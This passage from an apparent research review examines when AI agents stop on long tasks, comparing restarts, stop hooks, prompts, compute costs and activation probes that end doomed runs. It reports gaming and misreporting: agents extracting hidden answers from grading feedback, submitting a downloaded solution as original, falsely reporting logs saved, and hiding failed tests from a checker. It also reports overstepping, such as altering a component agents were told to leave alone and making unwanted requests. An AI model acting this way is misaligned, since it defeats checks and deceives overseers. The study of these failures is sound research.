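| Stop on low headroom, and restart when the agent quits | The best tuned simple rules, at half a budget of working time | +5.9 | +5.4 |

Restarting an agent after it quits helps mainly because the agent gets to use its leftover time. Restarts used an extra 26% of the time budget on AutoLab and 20% on FrontierSWE. With working time held equal, restarting did about as well on AutoLab as splitting the time between two shorter runs, and 9.6 points better on FrontierSWE. The models that stopped earliest gained the most. On AutoLab, restarts added 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

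Restarting after a stretch without progress does badly because it discards a partly improved program that may still have plenty of room to improve. Even after 30% of the AutoLab budget without progress, continuing beat a fresh run by 6.2 points. Hu and colleagues' live runs fit this result. In 51 of the 150 runs, the agent set a new best after going at least a quarter of the budget without one, though in 22 of those the improvement was 1% or less. In one run, Qwen's score stayed at 6.05 for almost seven hours and then rose to 8.58.

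The headroom rule did better than restarting on quits alone because it also ends runs that continue for too long. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on AutoLab, it added 14.2 points over simple rules tuned for that model, but it had little effect on the models that already stopped early. A version that used the length of the dry spell instead of headroom gained only 2.6 points on AutoLab and 1.2 on FrontierSWE. Stopping at the reference level, as a satisficer would, gained 2.4 points on AutoLab and nothing on FrontierSWE.

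Zheng and colleagues tuned the simple rules on the same data they used to evaluate them, which favours those rules. When they chose settings on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, the headroom rule still gained 6.3 and 5.5 points. The main obstacle to using this rule is that it needs other models' scores on the same task, which a user with a new job usually doesn't have. When they used the highest possible score as the reference level instead, the rule gained 2.4 points on AutoLab and had no clear effect on FrontierSWE.

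A replay also can't show what an agent would have done if the harness had prompted it to continue, so finding that out requires a live run.

### Refusing the stop

The easiest stops to correct are the accidental ones in the AutoLab runs, such as when an agent announced its next step but never took it. In 66% of these cases, another run by the same model did better. A short message telling the agent to continue would probably have been enough to keep it working.

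Infrathon and *EdgeBench* go further and use a stop hook to refuse every voluntary stop until time runs out. Hu and colleagues describe three runs in which the agent had declared completion and the hook sent it back:

| Agent and task | Score at the completion claim | Later score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, a faster attention calculation | 365.43 | 456.03 | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek, a faster training process | 40.81 | 46.53 | 14.0% |
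| Astra, a faster component of a model | 219.28 | 235.19 | 7.3% |

These three cases show most directly that an agent can claim completion too soon. The same agent continued from the same program, so we don't have to guess from other runs what it would have achieved. But Hu and colleagues selected the cases, and they don't report how often refusing to let an agent stop led to no improvement.

Of all 150 runs, 135 improved their best score in the second half of the time, mostly by a small amount. Among runs with a positive score at halfway, the median improvement was about 3%, while 33 runs gained more than 10%. An agent that stopped halfway would usually have lost little but sometimes a lot, and a period without improvement would not reliably have distinguished the two cases.

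Refusing to let an agent stop and restarting it are two ways to use time it would have left unused. EdgeBench compared one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour runs on 17 tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8. The continuous run scored 43.0, and the best of the short runs scored 36.1. In the continuous run, the agent kept its files and what it had learned from feedback, while in each short run it had to start over.

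Whether one long run beats several short ones depends on the task. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 six tasks, and compared one long run with the best of four runs that were each a quarter as long. The short runs reached 102.6% of the long run's score on tasks that involved improving a single calculation, but only 77.3% on complete training or serving systems. A large system takes a long time to understand, so starting again wastes more time. The results also differed by model. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on three.

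Neither comparison tests restarting an agent after it chooses to quit. An agent that treats its task as finished may make only cosmetic changes when the harness makes it continue, whereas a fresh agent might try another approach. To test this, researchers would have to wait until the agent quits in each live run, then randomly either refuse the stop or restart with a fresh agent.

Budget forcing, an earlier technique, applies the same idea to a single answer. It blocks the marker that a model uses to end its reasoning, so the model has to keep thinking. Zheng and colleagues trace the technique to a 2025 paper by Niklas Muennighoff and others, and describe it as a short version of a stop hook. An agent can use the extra time to run tests and see new results, while a model that is only thinking has to find its mistake by rereading its own reasoning.

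### Prompts and training examples

Prompts take less effort to set up than a special harness, but they are less dependable. GPT-6 Astra followed requests to work longer far more closely than Claude Fable 5.1 did. No prompt that Zhang and colleagues tried reliably made agents give up on a broken search tool.

EdgeBench tested two ways of keeping an agent focused over 12 hours. In goal mode, the harness prompts the agent to set a goal at the start and to mark it complete only after validating the work. In the Ralph loop, the harness repeatedly starts a new agent in the same folder. Each new agent reads a progress file updated by its predecessors and the feedback on their submissions. The ordinary harness already refused agents' attempts to stop, so the comparison measures what each method adds beyond that.

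Averaged over 14 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 26.1 with the ordinary harness, 31.8 with goal mode and 27.6 with the Ralph loop. GPT-5.5's scores barely changed, at 42.6, 43.1 and 43.4. Results on single tasks varied widely. When building the back end of a web application, GPT-5.4 scored 20.8 with the ordinary harness, 54.2 with goal mode and zero with the Ralph loop. With at most three runs for each combination, the averages are weak evidence that either method helps in general.

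Training examples can also change when an agent stops, but in the measured cases, such as the shortened runs that Yang and colleagues used, they mostly make agents stop sooner. To make agents stop later, a developer could try training on runs in which an agent claimed completion, continued and found a real improvement. The stop hooks in Infrathon and EdgeBench would produce such examples as a by-product. But the runs would need filtering, or the agent might learn to keep working when there is nothing left to improve.

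### What persistence costs

The most obvious drawback of keeping agents at work is the extra computation. In EdgeBench, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. The third and fourth hours added 6.7 points, but the last two added only 0.4. In Infrathon, the runs used more than 10,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Their second halves took roughly half of that time and produced a median gain of about 3%. A gain that small may justify the computation if the result will run in a data centre for years, but not if somebody needs it only once.

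Persistence is wasteful when the agent can't succeed. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave eight models software repair tasks with a planted obstacle, such as a file the agent had no permission to edit. When the obstacle required outside help, agents gathered enough evidence to recognise it in 98.6% of runs. Yet they used up their budget in 33.5%, often continuing for dozens of steps after the evidence was clear.

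Some of these agents also made requests that the user would not have wanted, mostly after they had enough evidence to stop. The researchers added a tool for handing the task to a human, which implied that leaving it unfinished was acceptable. With this tool, the share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the rate of undesired requests after the evidence was clear fell from 3.89% to 0.68%.

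A harness that refuses every stop keeps an agent working even when the goal is impossible. This matters little in Infrathon, where scores have no upper limit and there is usually something left to try, but it would be a poor default for ordinary repairs. Anthropic's goal command avoids the problem by letting its judge declare a goal impossible. However, the judge could also wrongly declare a difficult goal impossible, which would cause the early stop that the command is meant to prevent.

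*Knowing When to Stop* reviewed the reports that agents left for the human and found that stopping at the right time and handing over the task well were separate skills. If an agent stops promptly but doesn't explain the obstacle, the user has to find it again.

Long runs with repeated grading also give agents more opportunities to cheat. While building EdgeBench, ByteDance Seed found that some agents used the feedback on many submissions to work out hidden answers, or kept resubmitting to a partly random evaluation until they scored well by chance. The company changed or removed the affected tasks, limited how often agents could submit, and made the feedback less revealing.

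The reviewing model in Infrathon rejected several submissions. Claude Opus 5.5 had downloaded part of the human-made solution from the internet and submitted it as its own work. DeepSeek's program reported its logs as saved before it had finished writing them to disk, and GLM replaced part of a model that it had been instructed to leave alone. After the rejections, the agents corrected their work or went back to an earlier version.

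These cases don't show that refusing a stop causes cheating. Claude submitted the downloaded solution early in its run, when it had plenty of legitimate approaches left to try, and neither benchmark ran the same tasks with a harness that accepts stops. The clearest link is the Opus 4.8 session where the agent hid failed tests from a checker that wouldn't let it finish. Making stopping depend on a check gives the agent a reason to defeat the check, so the quality of the check matters more when a harness keeps agents at work.

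### Ending doomed runs early

A harness can end runs that are likely to fail and use the saved computation to let other runs continue longer. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predict failure from an agent's internal activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. A probe, a simple statistical model trained on earlier runs, estimates the risk of failure from these numbers. The harness checks this estimate after each of the first six rounds and ends the run if the risk is too high.

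The activations gave useful warning after the first round, when predictions based on the agent's visible behaviour, such as error messages and the length of its replies, were barely better than chance. Those predictions became useful only around the third or fourth round, and by then more than a third of the runs had finished.

The developer chooses what share of successful runs must survive all six checks. The researchers tested the method with three small models in TextCraft, where agents craft items by following recipes, and WebShop, where they shop for a product that matches a request. The table shows how many of the generated tokens it saved:

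| Model and environment | 90% of successful runs kept | 95% of successful runs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, TextCraft | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TextCraft | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TextCraft | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, WebShop | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WebShop | 24.7% | 13.6% |

Suppose 40 of 100 runs would succeed. At the 90% setting, the method ends about four of those 40 by mistake. If it saves 60% of the tokens, the same number of tokens covers about 250 runs, and around 90 of them would succeed. That is the best case in the table, and it assumes there are more tasks of the same kind.

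Using several checks can end more successful runs by mistake than using one. If two checks each keep 98% of successful runs, together they keep 98% when they would end the same successful runs and 96% when they would end different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore set the thresholds for all six checks together. At the 90% setting, the combination saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as many tokens as the best single check.

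The method has so far worked on small models and runs of at most 20 rounds. It requires access to the model's activations, which customers who use a commercial model over the internet normally don't have. Developers also need many successful runs to show that the method is safe. To be 95% confident that the checks keep at least 98% of successful runs, a developer needs about 149 successes on which the checks made no mistake. To show with the same confidence that they keep at least 99%, the developer needs about 299.
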